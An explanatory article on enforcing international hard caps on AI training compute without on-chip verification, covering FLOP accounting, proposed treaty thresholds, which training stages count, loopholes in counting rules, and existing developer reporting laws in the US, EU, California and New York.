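# Enforcing hard caps on training compute without hardware verification

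## What a hard cap on training compute is and what enforcing it takes

A hard cap on training compute is a rule that forbids training an artificial intelligence (AI) model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Researchers and campaign groups who fear that far more capable AI systems could escape human control have proposed such caps since 2023, usually as the core of an international treaty. No government has adopted one so far. Some governments have set compute thresholds in law, but they use them to decide which developers must report or take precautions, and training above the thresholds remains legal.

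Training a model means running a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model does well on a large body of example data. These adjustments require an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, and training compute is the total. Much of developers' progress has come from using more of it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) reports, using data from the research group Epoch AI, that the compute used to train the top models grew 1.5 billion-fold in fourteen years.

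A cap is easy to write into a treaty but harder to enforce, because nobody can directly read the total compute used in training off a finished model. An authority has to know who holds the chips, what the chips are running, and whether anyone is training at an undeclared site. A cap binds when parties that could exceed it stay below it because of the rule and its enforcement.

### Counting the computation

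The unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP measures an amount. FLOP/s, or FLOP per second, measures the speed of a chip or of a cluster, which is a group of chips wired together to work on one job. Many documents write both as "FLOPs", so a reader has to check which one a given limit means. For a single training run:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed per chip (FLOP/s) × utilisation × duration (seconds)

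Peak speed is the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet. Chips do not sustain it in real training because they spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips. Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed they sustain.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* illustrates the formula with sixteen H100 chips, which would need 730 days to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants a halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task.) The H100, an Nvidia chip that is the usual yardstick for AI hardware, peaks at just under 2×10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers. At 50% utilisation, sixteen of them deliver 16 × 1.98×10¹⁵ × 0.5, or about 1.6×10¹⁶ FLOP/s, so 10²⁴ FLOP takes 63 million seconds, or 730 days. MIRI doesn't state the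 assumptions behind its figure, but these match the ones its researchers use for cost estimates in the draft treaty to which the example belongs, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

An H100 processes 16-bit numbers at about half the speed of 8-bit numbers, so the same sixteen chips would need four years instead of two to do the run in 16-bit. The total FLOP would be the same, although the 8-bit arithmetic is less precise. A cap therefore has to specify how to count operations of different precision.

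Clusters also contain chips of different makes and ages. To compare them, analysts convert their computing capacity to H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one H100. The conversion has the same weakness as the formula, since newer chips gain more speed at low precision than at high precision.

### Forbidding, reporting, and limiting the cluster

A hard cap on training compute forbids any training run above a set threshold. Most compute thresholds in law and policy are instead reporting thresholds, which allow training above the line but require the developer to declare it or meet further duties. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since rescinded, worked this way. As Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes, it attached reporting duties to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and, separately, to data centres with a theoretical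 maximum of 10²⁰ FLOP/s and fast internal networking. Many proposals contain both kinds of threshold, with a band of permitted but supervised training below the cap.

Fenwick's example also shows that a rule can limit either a training run or a cluster of chips. A run cap limits the total computation used to train one model, however long the training takes and whatever chips perform it. A cluster cap limits the number of chips in a cluster, or their combined computing speed, whatever they are used for. An inspector can check a cluster cap by counting hardware, but checking a run cap requires knowing what the hardware did over weeks or months.

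Proposals combine the two because a small enough cluster turns a forbidden run into a very long one. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, an H100 delivers about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of useful work, and the formula then gives these approximate times to reach three totals that appear in current proposals:

| H100 chips | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 2,000 years |
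| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 4 months |

Scher and colleagues would prohibit clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents, about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025, outside monitored facilities. A developer could still break the training cap with a cluster just under that size, but a single run would take two years, which MIRI calls unprecedentedly long and possibly detectable. The same cluster would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which supervision of training would begin under their treaty.

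### The caps on offer

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares how eight proposals would enforce an agreement and lists compute limits for four recent ones. The limits differ by a factor of a thousand. Three come from the MIRI draft, *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The fourth, a strict limit of 10²⁵ FLOP attributed to Al Ramiah and colleagues, is an error. Their paper does not specify its own limit and cites 10²⁵ only as an example from other regulatory proposals, where exceeding it triggers "higher scrutiny".

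| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Limit on speed or cluster size | Lower tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP; 10²³ FLOP for further training of an existing model | More than 16 H100-equivalents only in monitored facilities | Approval and monitoring from 10²² FLOP |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure of its own; 10²⁵ FLOP as an example | None of its own; 10²⁰ FLOP/s for a cluster as an example | Not specified |
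| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | Licence from 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁷ FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s for running a model | Reports from 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |

Aguirre's speed limit applies to inference, the running of a finished model, and restricts how much computation per second may go into the model's outputs. It does not limit the size of a training cluster. It covers inference because a model can also gain ability by computing more while it works on a problem, which a limit on training alone would miss. In the scheme of Miotti and colleagues, the lower-tier licences would also provide information to whoever enforces the cap. A policy brief from ControlAI, the campaign group that Miotti leads, would require cloud companies and data centres above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s to track their hardware and verify their customers' identities.

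The low cap and the high ones serve different aims. Scher and colleagues want to stop general AI capabilities close to their current level. Their cap is below the training compute of several models that already existed when they wrote, including DeepSeek-R1 (roughly 4×10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (roughly 5×10²⁴ FLOP). Their treaty would let people keep using such models but not train new ones at that scale. Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP was higher than the training compute of any model at the time. He means it as a backstop against runaway superintelligence, and concedes that a compute limit, unless it is quite low, is unlikely to prevent human-level general AI powerful enough to do serious harm. He relies on strict liability and licensing to address that risk.

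The treaty form goes back to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023), which sets out thirteen articles modelled partly on the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Its "Moratorium Threshold" would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, and its "Danger Threshold" would subject systems to regulation from 10²¹ FLOP. The parties would review the ban in Geneva at least once a year, and states would report the amounts and locations of their large concentrations of advanced hardware. The draft counts only 32-bit operations as FLOP, so it leaves open how to count the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic that developers now use for most training. Miotti's figure has since risen a thousandfold, from 10²⁴ in this draft to 10²⁷ in *A Narrow Path*.

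Some of these caps have an exception. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, describe plans that would let only one international laboratory train above the cap. The policy analyst Bilge proposed a cap of 10²³ FLOP, and Miotti and Wasil proposed 10²⁴. The cap is just as hard for everyone else, but one very large cluster remains, and the enforcing authority has to guard it.

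### Why compute, and how good a proxy it is

These proposals cap compute as a proxy for capability, which is the underlying concern. They use compute mainly because a developer has to decide how many chips to use, and for how long, before a run begins, so the total is predictable and an authority can refuse permission in advance. MIRI, adapting a list from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), adds that outsiders can in principle verify the amount by monitoring chips, and that using more compute costs more money. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars, so hobbyists and ordinary computer users would not cross a threshold at that level by accident.

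Compute also depends on physical goods, unlike software, which crosses borders at no cost. Aguirre argues that large amounts of computation resemble enriched uranium in being scarce, expensive and hard to produce. The supply chain is unusually narrow, so a government that wants to track AI hardware has few manufacturers to monitor. Koopmanschap and Barten note that ASML alone makes the machines for the most advanced chip lithography, TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

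The main objection is that compute is only a rough measure of danger. Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and keeps changing. A model with better data and algorithms can outperform one trained with more compute, and the compute needed for a given ability falls every year. Further training after the main run and extra computation during use can also add abilities that the original total does not reflect. Heim and Koessler (2024) accepted much of this but defended compute thresholds as a first filter for identifying models that deserve closer scrutiny.

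A filter has a more modest job than a hard cap. A developer whose harmless model is caught by a filter loses some time on paperwork, but a hard cap would prevent the model from being trained at all. If the cap misses a dangerous model, there may be no later check to catch it.

Defenders of hard caps reply that nobody can measure a model's capabilities until the model exists, and that may be too late. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that even then, evaluations for dangerous capabilities do not cover failures nobody has thought to test for. They would use evaluations in a supporting role, to lower the compute threshold whenever a model reaches a given level of performance with less compute than its predecessors needed.

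Prediction does not solve the problem either. Researchers have found "scaling laws" that relate training compute to a model's error in predicting text, but MIRI explains that this error has no fixed relation to any dangerous ability, and that the laws hold only while algorithms and data quality stay the same. MIRI acknowledges that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a superintelligence, and that adopting a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be a gamble that this amount is too little to train one. It argues for a low cap as a precaution, just as a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead should brake.

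The reply is a good argument for some limit that an authority can apply in advance, and compute is the best candidate anyone has proposed. It gives much less support to any particular figure. Proposals motivated by broadly similar fears set caps that range over a factor of a thousand, which is about what one would expect if the figures were chosen under deep uncertainty.

### Three tasks for the enforcer

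Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that, once the parties have agreed on a cap, any computing capacity large enough to break it must be under some form of control. They derive three tasks from this principle.

One task is to keep known chips within the rules. The authority knows that a data centre exists and what it contains, and must make sure that nobody trains a forbidden model there. It can use inspectors, cameras, power measurements and audits of declared runs. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this task to be manageable because the authority can, as a crude fallback, cut a facility's power if monitoring leaves doubts about it.

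Enforcing a cap also involves preventing new chips from being diverted between the factory and the data centre. This requires tracking each chip through fabrication, packaging, sale and installation, and refusing transfers to buyers outside the agreement. The fallback is to halt production, which is feasible because there are few suppliers.

The remaining task is to find hidden chips, meaning existing chips that no one declared when the agreement began. The authority cannot cut the power to a building it does not know about. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that this part of enforcement fails first as the cap gets lower. According to open research, satellite imagery and similar methods find most facilities down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is trying to hide them, and detection gets much harder below that.

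The level of the cap determines much of the difficulty of enforcement, as that figure and the table of training times together show. A secret site of 10,000 H100s needs about three years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, which is long enough for a leak, a defector or a suspicious electricity bill to expose it. The same site passes 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over a day. A stricter cap gives more protection if everyone obeys it, but it requires the authority to find much smaller facilities. MIRI acknowledges this trade-off and says that it gave ease of monitoring little weight when it chose its thresholds.

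These tasks depend on each other. The search for hidden capacity can end only if every newly made chip goes into a monitored facility, because otherwise the undeclared stock keeps growing. Even flawless supervision of declared sites achieves little if hidden clusters stay hidden, because, in Koopmanschap and Barten's words, the regime then "monitors only the compute that actors choose to show". Yet most of the detail in the eight proposals they reviewed concerns declared facilities.

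Their optimism about the other two tasks deserves some skepticism because it rests on reasoning about what inspectors and factory controls could do, and nobody has run such a regime. They also set aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, and what happens after someone catches a violator. Cutting off a data centre's electricity is technically trivial, but it is unclear whether an international body could get a major power to do that to its own leading company.

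### Enforcement without hardware verification

Many plans for compute caps rely partly on hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features of a chip or its firmware (the built-in software that controls it) that report, limit or license the chip's use. A chip might count its own operations and stop at a quota, block connections to chips outside an approved list, or produce cryptographic proof of what it computed. Aguirre's scheme centres on such mechanisms and would require any fast-connected cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s to get regular permission from a remote "governor". He holds that existing chips have the features needed for a first version.

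Al Ramiah and colleagues are less optimistic about the strong versions, expecting tamper-proof counters to need several years of research and either redesigned chips or secure modules fitted to existing ones. They estimate that licensing through a firmware update could arrive within a year, but it would offer little resistance to tampering.

Enforcing a cap "without hardware verification" means doing without all of these. It excludes any assurance that comes from the chip's own circuits or firmware. A good deal remains:

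- reports from developers, and from the cloud companies that rent out chips
- registries and sales records that show who holds which chips
- satellite images and electricity data that may reveal undeclared sites
- inspections, interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers
- off-chip checks, in which equipment outside the chip, such as a power meter or a network monitor, measures its activity

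Whether this restriction allows a measuring device depends on where the device is located. A power meter on the cable that feeds a rack of chips is allowed, but a counter inside the chip is not, even if both are used to estimate the same number of operations.

Scher and colleagues come closest to a full treaty built on such means, at least for its opening phase. Signatories would find existing chips through intelligence work, mandatory reporting and inspections, and move every concentration above 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to these facilities while engineers developed on-chip tools that could later reduce the burden of inspection. The design depends on physical access because, they argue, nobody can verify what a chip is doing with current technology without first knowing where it is, and an owner whose chips have not been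 located can simply decline to install the firmware update. The plan is weakest for small clusters, and MIRI itself says that a cluster of 16 H100s probably cannot be monitored reliably.

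## Which computation counts toward the cap

A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on "a training run" needs a definition of where a run begins and ends, because developers build a model in stages, often over many months, and reuse material from earlier models. Whether a model is legal can depend on which of that work counts toward the total.

The European Union has had to decide which computation counts toward a reporting threshold. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once the "cumulative" computation used to train it passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and then puts extra duties on the developer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how to add up that figure. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Erben and colleagues studied the same problem for the Commission's Joint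 Research Centre and reached different answers on several points. Scher and colleagues wrote their definitions for a prohibition rather than a reporting threshold.

### Where a run begins and ends

Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, essentially its weights. Pre-training is the long initial stage on a broad mass of data. Post-training is any training that follows, including fine-tuning on smaller, specially prepared data and reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and learns from the attempts that score well. Their draft treats post-training as a separate run, and neither its definitions nor its article on training limits contains a rule for adding successive runs together. Read literally, the draft would let a developer pre-train a new model with just under 10²⁴ FLOP and then put it through several more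 runs.

The European Commission counts compute cumulatively over a model's "lifecycle", which begins with the large pre-training run. It treats all later development by the same company, or on its behalf, as work on the same model, even after release. Erben and colleagues propose counting any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

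Under all three texts, developers cannot count low-precision operations at a reduced rate. The Commission counts every operation once, whatever its precision, as do Erben and colleagues. Scher and colleagues use either the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher.

### Stage by stage

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Scher and colleagues |
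|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning and other post-training | Counts | Counts, with an exemption for small items | A separate run, with a limit of 10²³ FLOP |
| Generating training data with another model (synthetic data) | Counts if the data are private | Does not count if other developers could reuse the data | No explicit rule |
| Training a "teacher" model that a new model learns to imitate (distillation) | Does not count | Does not count | No explicit rule |
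| Training several models and merging their weights | Counts for every component | Counts a shared base once; for some designs, counts only the largest component | No explicit rule |
| Failed and exploratory runs | Do not count | Do not count | Each is a run; so is a large search over training settings |

The cap has to count pre-training, which in 2025 still took most of the computation behind a typical model. Post-training's share has been growing. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning on example answers took about 1% of the pre-training total for Meta's Llama 3 405B, while DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of its budget for DeepSeek-R1 on post-training. If the cap didn't cover post-training, a developer could stop pre-training just short of the limit and put the rest of its computation into the later stages.

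Reinforcement learning is easy to undercount because generating the attempts can take far more computation than learning from them. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4×10¹³ FLOP, and training on that move took about 10¹¹. Counting only the weight updates would have captured less than a five-hundredth of the computation. The self-play counts under the two-question test because the games depended on the program's state at the time.

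The same researchers would let developers leave small items out of detailed tracking if together they make up less than 20% of the total. This matters little for a reporting threshold. But under a hard cap, a developer could count exactly 10²⁴ FLOP while the true total approached 1.25×10²⁴, and post-training can improve a model a lot with less than the uncounted 0.25×10²⁴ FLOP. Their study cites a small model whose score on a standard test of mathematical reasoning rose from 45% to 68% after fine-tuning that used about 2% of its original training compute.

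The two European texts differ most on synthetic data. Suppose a model generates 100 answers and the developer trains a model of the same size on the best ten. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word), and training on it takes about six. Generation therefore takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60, so a rule that ignored generation would miss more than three quarters of the total. The European Commission counts the generation of all 100 answers, including the 90 discarded ones. It exempts publicly accessible synthetic data because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. A developer could therefore reduce its counted compute by publishing the data.

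Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate reusable synthetic data, even though the Act's preamble lists this generation among the activities that count. They argue that an auditor can hardly tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote, or which model wrote them. UltraFeedback, a dataset used in post-training, drew on 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute use. Counting generation would also penalise a company that makes its own data over a rival that buys the same data. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone can measure the compute used for generation, but the amount may still be large.

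Distillation lets a new model gain abilities from an existing one, the teacher, without repeating the teacher's training. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that this can reduce training compute by up to a factor of about ten, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might perform like one trained with 10²⁵. If the teacher's training counted toward the cap, nobody could legally distil from a model above the cap, and the teacher's compute would be added to the total of every model distilled from it. If it didn't count, developers could use existing models to get around the cap, and Scher and colleagues put the number of existing models above 10²⁴ FLOP at between 50 and 100 in mid-2025. Under their draft, runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on an approved list, so the authority could prohibit distillation in those runs by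 leaving it off the list.

The choice of rule can change a merged model's total tenfold. Suppose a developer combines ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ FLOP, into a mixture-of-experts, a design in which only some of several sub-networks run on each input. The Commission counts the compute used to train all the weights that go into a model, which gives 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest component, 10²⁵ FLOP, because combining models adds much less ability than the sum suggests. They concede that a developer could hide computation this way, and would reconsider if anyone did. A hard cap gives developers much more reason to try this than a reporting duty does.

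Both European texts exclude failed and exploratory runs, on the view that these improve a model only through what people learn from them. If such runs counted, a less skilled developer would use up more of its cap than a skilled one to produce the same model. But excluding them means a developer could label a run a failure and then start the next one from its weights. The Commission's rule on reused weights closes this loophole if someone can trace where the weights came from.

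### A permitted model, improved by four teams

Under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could train a model with 9×10²³ FLOP and publish its weights. Four unrelated teams could then improve it, each starting from the previous team's version and using another 2×10²³ FLOP. The final model would have taken 1.7×10²⁴ FLOP of training in total.

| Rule | Largest total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per run | 9×10²³ FLOP, for the original run | Nobody breaks the cap |
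| Per model, counting all earlier training of the same weights | 1.7×10²⁴ FLOP | The first team breaks it, at 1.1×10²⁴ |
| Per developer | 9×10²³ FLOP, for the original developer; 2×10²³ for each team | Nobody breaks the cap |

If one company did all five runs, its total would be 1.7×10²⁴ FLOP and it would break a per-developer cap. A per-developer rule thus treats the same final model differently depending on who owns the teams. It also forbids harmless training, because a company that trained two unrelated models with 9×10²³ FLOP each would be over the limit even though neither model is. The rule must also set a period for adding up compute, or every company would eventually use up its allowance.

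The EU's rule for modified models would not cover the chain. The European Commission treats someone who modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model, with a provider's duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. The first team in the example adds 22%, and the later teams add smaller shares. If each team compares its work with the version it received, eight successive modifications of just under a third would multiply the total almost tenfold, since (4/3)⁸ is about 10. A hard cap with the same rule would have a serious loophole, because compute could grow that much without anyone becoming a provider.

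A lower percentage helps only a little. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that US rules count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, because they find that fine-tuning with 14.4% produces a statistically significant performance gain of about 2%. That rule would catch the first team, but not one that used 14% at a time. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed amount instead of a percentage. Fine-tuning a model the bill already covered would have created a new covered model if it took at least 3×10²⁵ FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

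Scher and colleagues also set a fixed limit on post-training, 10²³ FLOP. Anyone can download the weights of many older models, so they consider it infeasible to stop people from using those models but feasible to stop large modifications. The wording covers any post-training run, although they explain in the accompanying notes that the limit is meant for models older than the treaty. The limit is strict by recent standards. DeepSeek-R1's post-training used about 8×10²³ FLOP (20% of roughly 4×10²⁴), eight times the limit.

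However, the limit still applies to each run, so eight permitted runs could reach the same total. The approval procedure is the obstacle. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors with access to the code and data would have to consent in writing, and they could refuse the next run in a chain. A developer could avoid needing their consent by keeping every run below 10²² FLOP, but it would then need 80 runs to add 8×10²³ FLOP, which would take about 19 months on an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s.

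A per-model total closes the gap more directly, but it makes a team that modifies an existing model responsible for computation that someone else performed. That is fair only if the team can find out how much computation the original model used. The Commission expects that some modifiers will not know this figure and lets them use a third of the legal threshold as the test instead. Under a cap, developers would need to declare a total for each model they publish, and each team that modified the model would add its own computation to that total.

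### Computation at the time of use

None of these rules covers the extra computation a model does during use, such as writing out a long chain of reasoning or producing many answers and selecting the best. This computation doesn't change the model's weights, so it doesn't add to the training total.

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation than is optimal during use usually reduces training compute by a factor of about 100. For mathematics and coding, they estimate a reduction of 1,000 to 10,000 times, in exchange for 100,000 to a million times more computation during use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) illustrates the same tradeoff with a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training but may need only 10²⁴ if the model compensates during use. If that ratio holds, a cap meant to keep models below the performance of a 10²⁶ FLOP run would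 have to be near 10²⁴ FLOP. These figures are rough, and Pistillo and Villalobos note that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure such savings. Every answer also requires the extra computation, which limits how many people could use a model this way but not what one well-funded user could do with it.

According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), teaching a model to benefit from longer computation can take very little additional training and still bring significant gains. The paper cites a reported ratio of about one to four between computation for training and computation for use, and its authors expect the share for use to grow.

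Existing law offers no model for closing this gap. Ansari finds that the EU threshold, the revoked American one and Britain's non-statutory approach all omit computation during use. Erben and colleagues count it only where it forms part of training, because it otherwise happens after the developer's work is done. Scher and colleagues leave it out because controlling it would require more invasive measures. They propose instead to stop training before anyone has built a model that could do catastrophic harm in use. Their approach therefore depends entirely on a low cap, and they acknowledge that more effective computation during use would threaten the agreement.

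Rules on how trained models are used are possible in principle, as Aguirre's proposed speed limit shows. Ansari reviews twenty mechanisms for monitoring or controlling model use and finds that fifteen already have a commercial technical basis. But he rates none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself, which is the kind of party a treaty has to guard against.

### What an auditor could check from records

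An auditor with only a company's records can estimate a run's total compute either from chips, hours and utilisation or from the model's design. For many language models, the design-based estimate is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens processed in training. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 estimates. The European Commission accepts reports that are accurate to within 30%, so a run reported at 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.3×10²⁴. To be sure that runs stay under a 10²⁴ cap with the same tolerance, an authority would have to require reported totals below about 7.7×10²³.

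This makes a per-run rule the easiest to audit, but the example of the four teams shows how little it would prevent. A per-developer rule is harder to audit because the auditor has to separate training from serving customers, and hardware records show only how much the chips computed, not what for. A per-model rule requires the record of each run to also include the weights it started from and their declared compute total. An auditor could trace those weights through the logs within one company, but would have to rely on the total published with the weights if they came from another company.

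Definitions that depend on a computation's purpose are much harder to apply. Records of chip use don't show whether an experiment helped only through what staff learned from it, who generated a purchased dataset, or whether a model was trained on a rival's outputs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' own figures. None has set up an independent technical way to check for distillation, fine-tuning or runs split across reporting boundaries.

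A hard cap is most workable when it applies to the cumulative compute used for each set of weights. The total should count everything computed in the training job, including the model's own generated attempts, with no exemption for small items. Outside data and teacher models fit better under rules about permitted techniques, because an auditor has no reliable compute figure to add for them.

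## Reports by the developers themselves

The simplest way to learn how much compute went into a model is to ask the company that trained it. The company scheduled the job and paid for the chips, so it has the figure or can work it out, which the public usually can't. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, found no company-reported figure for any of the leading models on her timeline, and half of all notable models lack even an outside estimate. Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, warns that outside estimates can be off by a factor of 30 or more. With that margin, an estimate of 10²⁴ FLOP is consistent with any true total from about 3×10²² to 3×10²⁵, so nobody could use it to prove that a developer broke a cap of 10²⁴.

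### What a declaration can establish

In a declaration, the developer states which model it trained, how many chips it used, how long the run lasted, and how much compute it used in total. Declarations are useful mainly because lying in one can carry a penalty. Once a company officer has signed a figure, a prosecutor with a contradicting document or witness only has to show that the figure was false, not that the model was dangerous. An inspector can also test the declaration's specific claims, since 5,000 chips running for six weeks should leave matching logs and electricity bills.

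However, a declaration cannot show that no other run took place, because a company can report one run accurately and do another elsewhere without reporting it. So a reporting system can fail in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

Engineers can make honest errors, such as misjudging utilisation or forgetting a stage of training. Clear counting rules and a safety margin below the cap can deal with these.

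A false figure for a declared run is harder to deal with, but the auditor at least knows which run to check. Suppose a company declares 9×10²³ FLOP for a model with 100 billion parameters that it trained on 5 trillion tokens. Training compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, would be 3×10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the declared total. To hide the discrepancy, the company would also have to falsify the model's size or the amount of data, and then make the chip logs match. The auditor could also re-run part of the declared workload.

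If a company doesn't report a training run, the auditor has no figure to check, and the authority cannot tell whether the company obeyed the cap or hid a violation. The authority can require companies to sign regular statements that they have done no runs above a given size beyond those they reported. A company hiding such a run would then have to sign a false statement, which makes the consequences of getting caught worse, but someone still has to discover the run.

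### The reporting duties that have existed

Several governments have attached duties to training compute, but none of these rules is a cap.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 came closest to requiring the advance notice that a cap needs. Its rules for developers applied to companies that were training, or intended to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These companies had to tell the federal government about the training, how they protected the weights, and how the model did in safety tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law under which wilfully withholding required information is a crime.

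President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari counts the order as proof that governments can administer compute-based reporting, but notes that nobody tested the accuracy of the reports against a developer trying to cheat. Calling the order proof seems too strong, because the Commerce Department proposed a rule for regular quarterly reports in September 2024 and never finalised it.

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that a model will pass it. The developer may argue in the same notification that its model poses no systemic risk. This is the strongest reporting duty in force because the Commission can demand documents and fine a company for supplying misleading ones, but the process still starts with the developer's own compute figure.

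California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses compute only to decide which developers the law covers. Its text (*California SB 53*, 2025, in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer. When the developer releases such a model, it must publish a report with its contact details, the release date, the supported languages, the intended uses and a few similar items, but not the training compute. A company that decided, rightly or wrongly, that its model had taken 9×10²⁵ operations would have no duty to publish the report, and nobody would receive a compute figure to dispute.

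A report at release also comes too late, because the training that a cap forbids has already happened. If a large developer uses a model only internally, the state receives confidential summaries of its risk assessments, normally every three months. The law bans false statements about catastrophic risk and about the company's compliance with its own safety framework, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. According to a California State Assembly analysis, legislators added this exemption late and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

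New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the governor signed amendments in March 2026 that align it with the California law. Both laws now use a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and a $500 million revenue test for "large" developers, which have heavier duties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes one addition, a statement of identity, offices and owners that large developers must file every two years. The state will publish a list of those that have filed. This statement doesn't include compute either. But the new oversight office can impose further reporting requirements, so it could probably ask for training compute totals without a new statute.

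| Rule | Who reports | When | Maximum penalty | Check on the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Developers training or planning a model above 10²⁶ operations | On an ongoing basis, including before training | A year in prison and a $10,000 fine, under the Defense Production Act | None |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that a model will | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can demand documents; no independent measurement |
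| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | At release | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | None; no figure required |
| New York RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | At release; ownership statement every two years | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations; $1,000 a day for a missing statement | None; no figure required |

Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's note *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The audits' usefulness for enforcing a cap will depend on whether auditors have to examine training compute.

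California's legislators seem to have noticed the weakness in their definition. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year and to favour definitions that someone other than the developer can verify.

### Verified compute allocation disclosures

A developer can publish its training compute without giving readers a way to check the number. In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 public claims by 12 AI model developers and could directly verify only 21% of them from what the companies had released alongside them. The claims were about things like performance and safety, but a compute total published on its own would be no easier to verify.

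The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for its scenario *AI 2027*, proposed a more demanding kind of report in November 2026, which it calls verified compute allocation disclosures. A company would account for all of its computation, not just the runs it considers large. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe four steps:

1. The company logs every workload in GPU-hours (one AI chip running for one hour). Each entry records the type of chip, the time and who ran the job. Entries for research jobs also include the code and datasets, and point to any further jobs they started.
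2. The company converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and classifies each job by whether it helps to make AI more capable. AI classifiers and human reviewers share this work. The company also estimates how much of its capacity sat idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, together with its method and an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that it classified as unrelated to capabilities.
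4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

In one example, a company spends 66% of its compute on capabilities research, including 2% that serves customers but also produces training data. Another 19% only serves customers, and the remaining 15% goes to safeguards, other research and idle chips.

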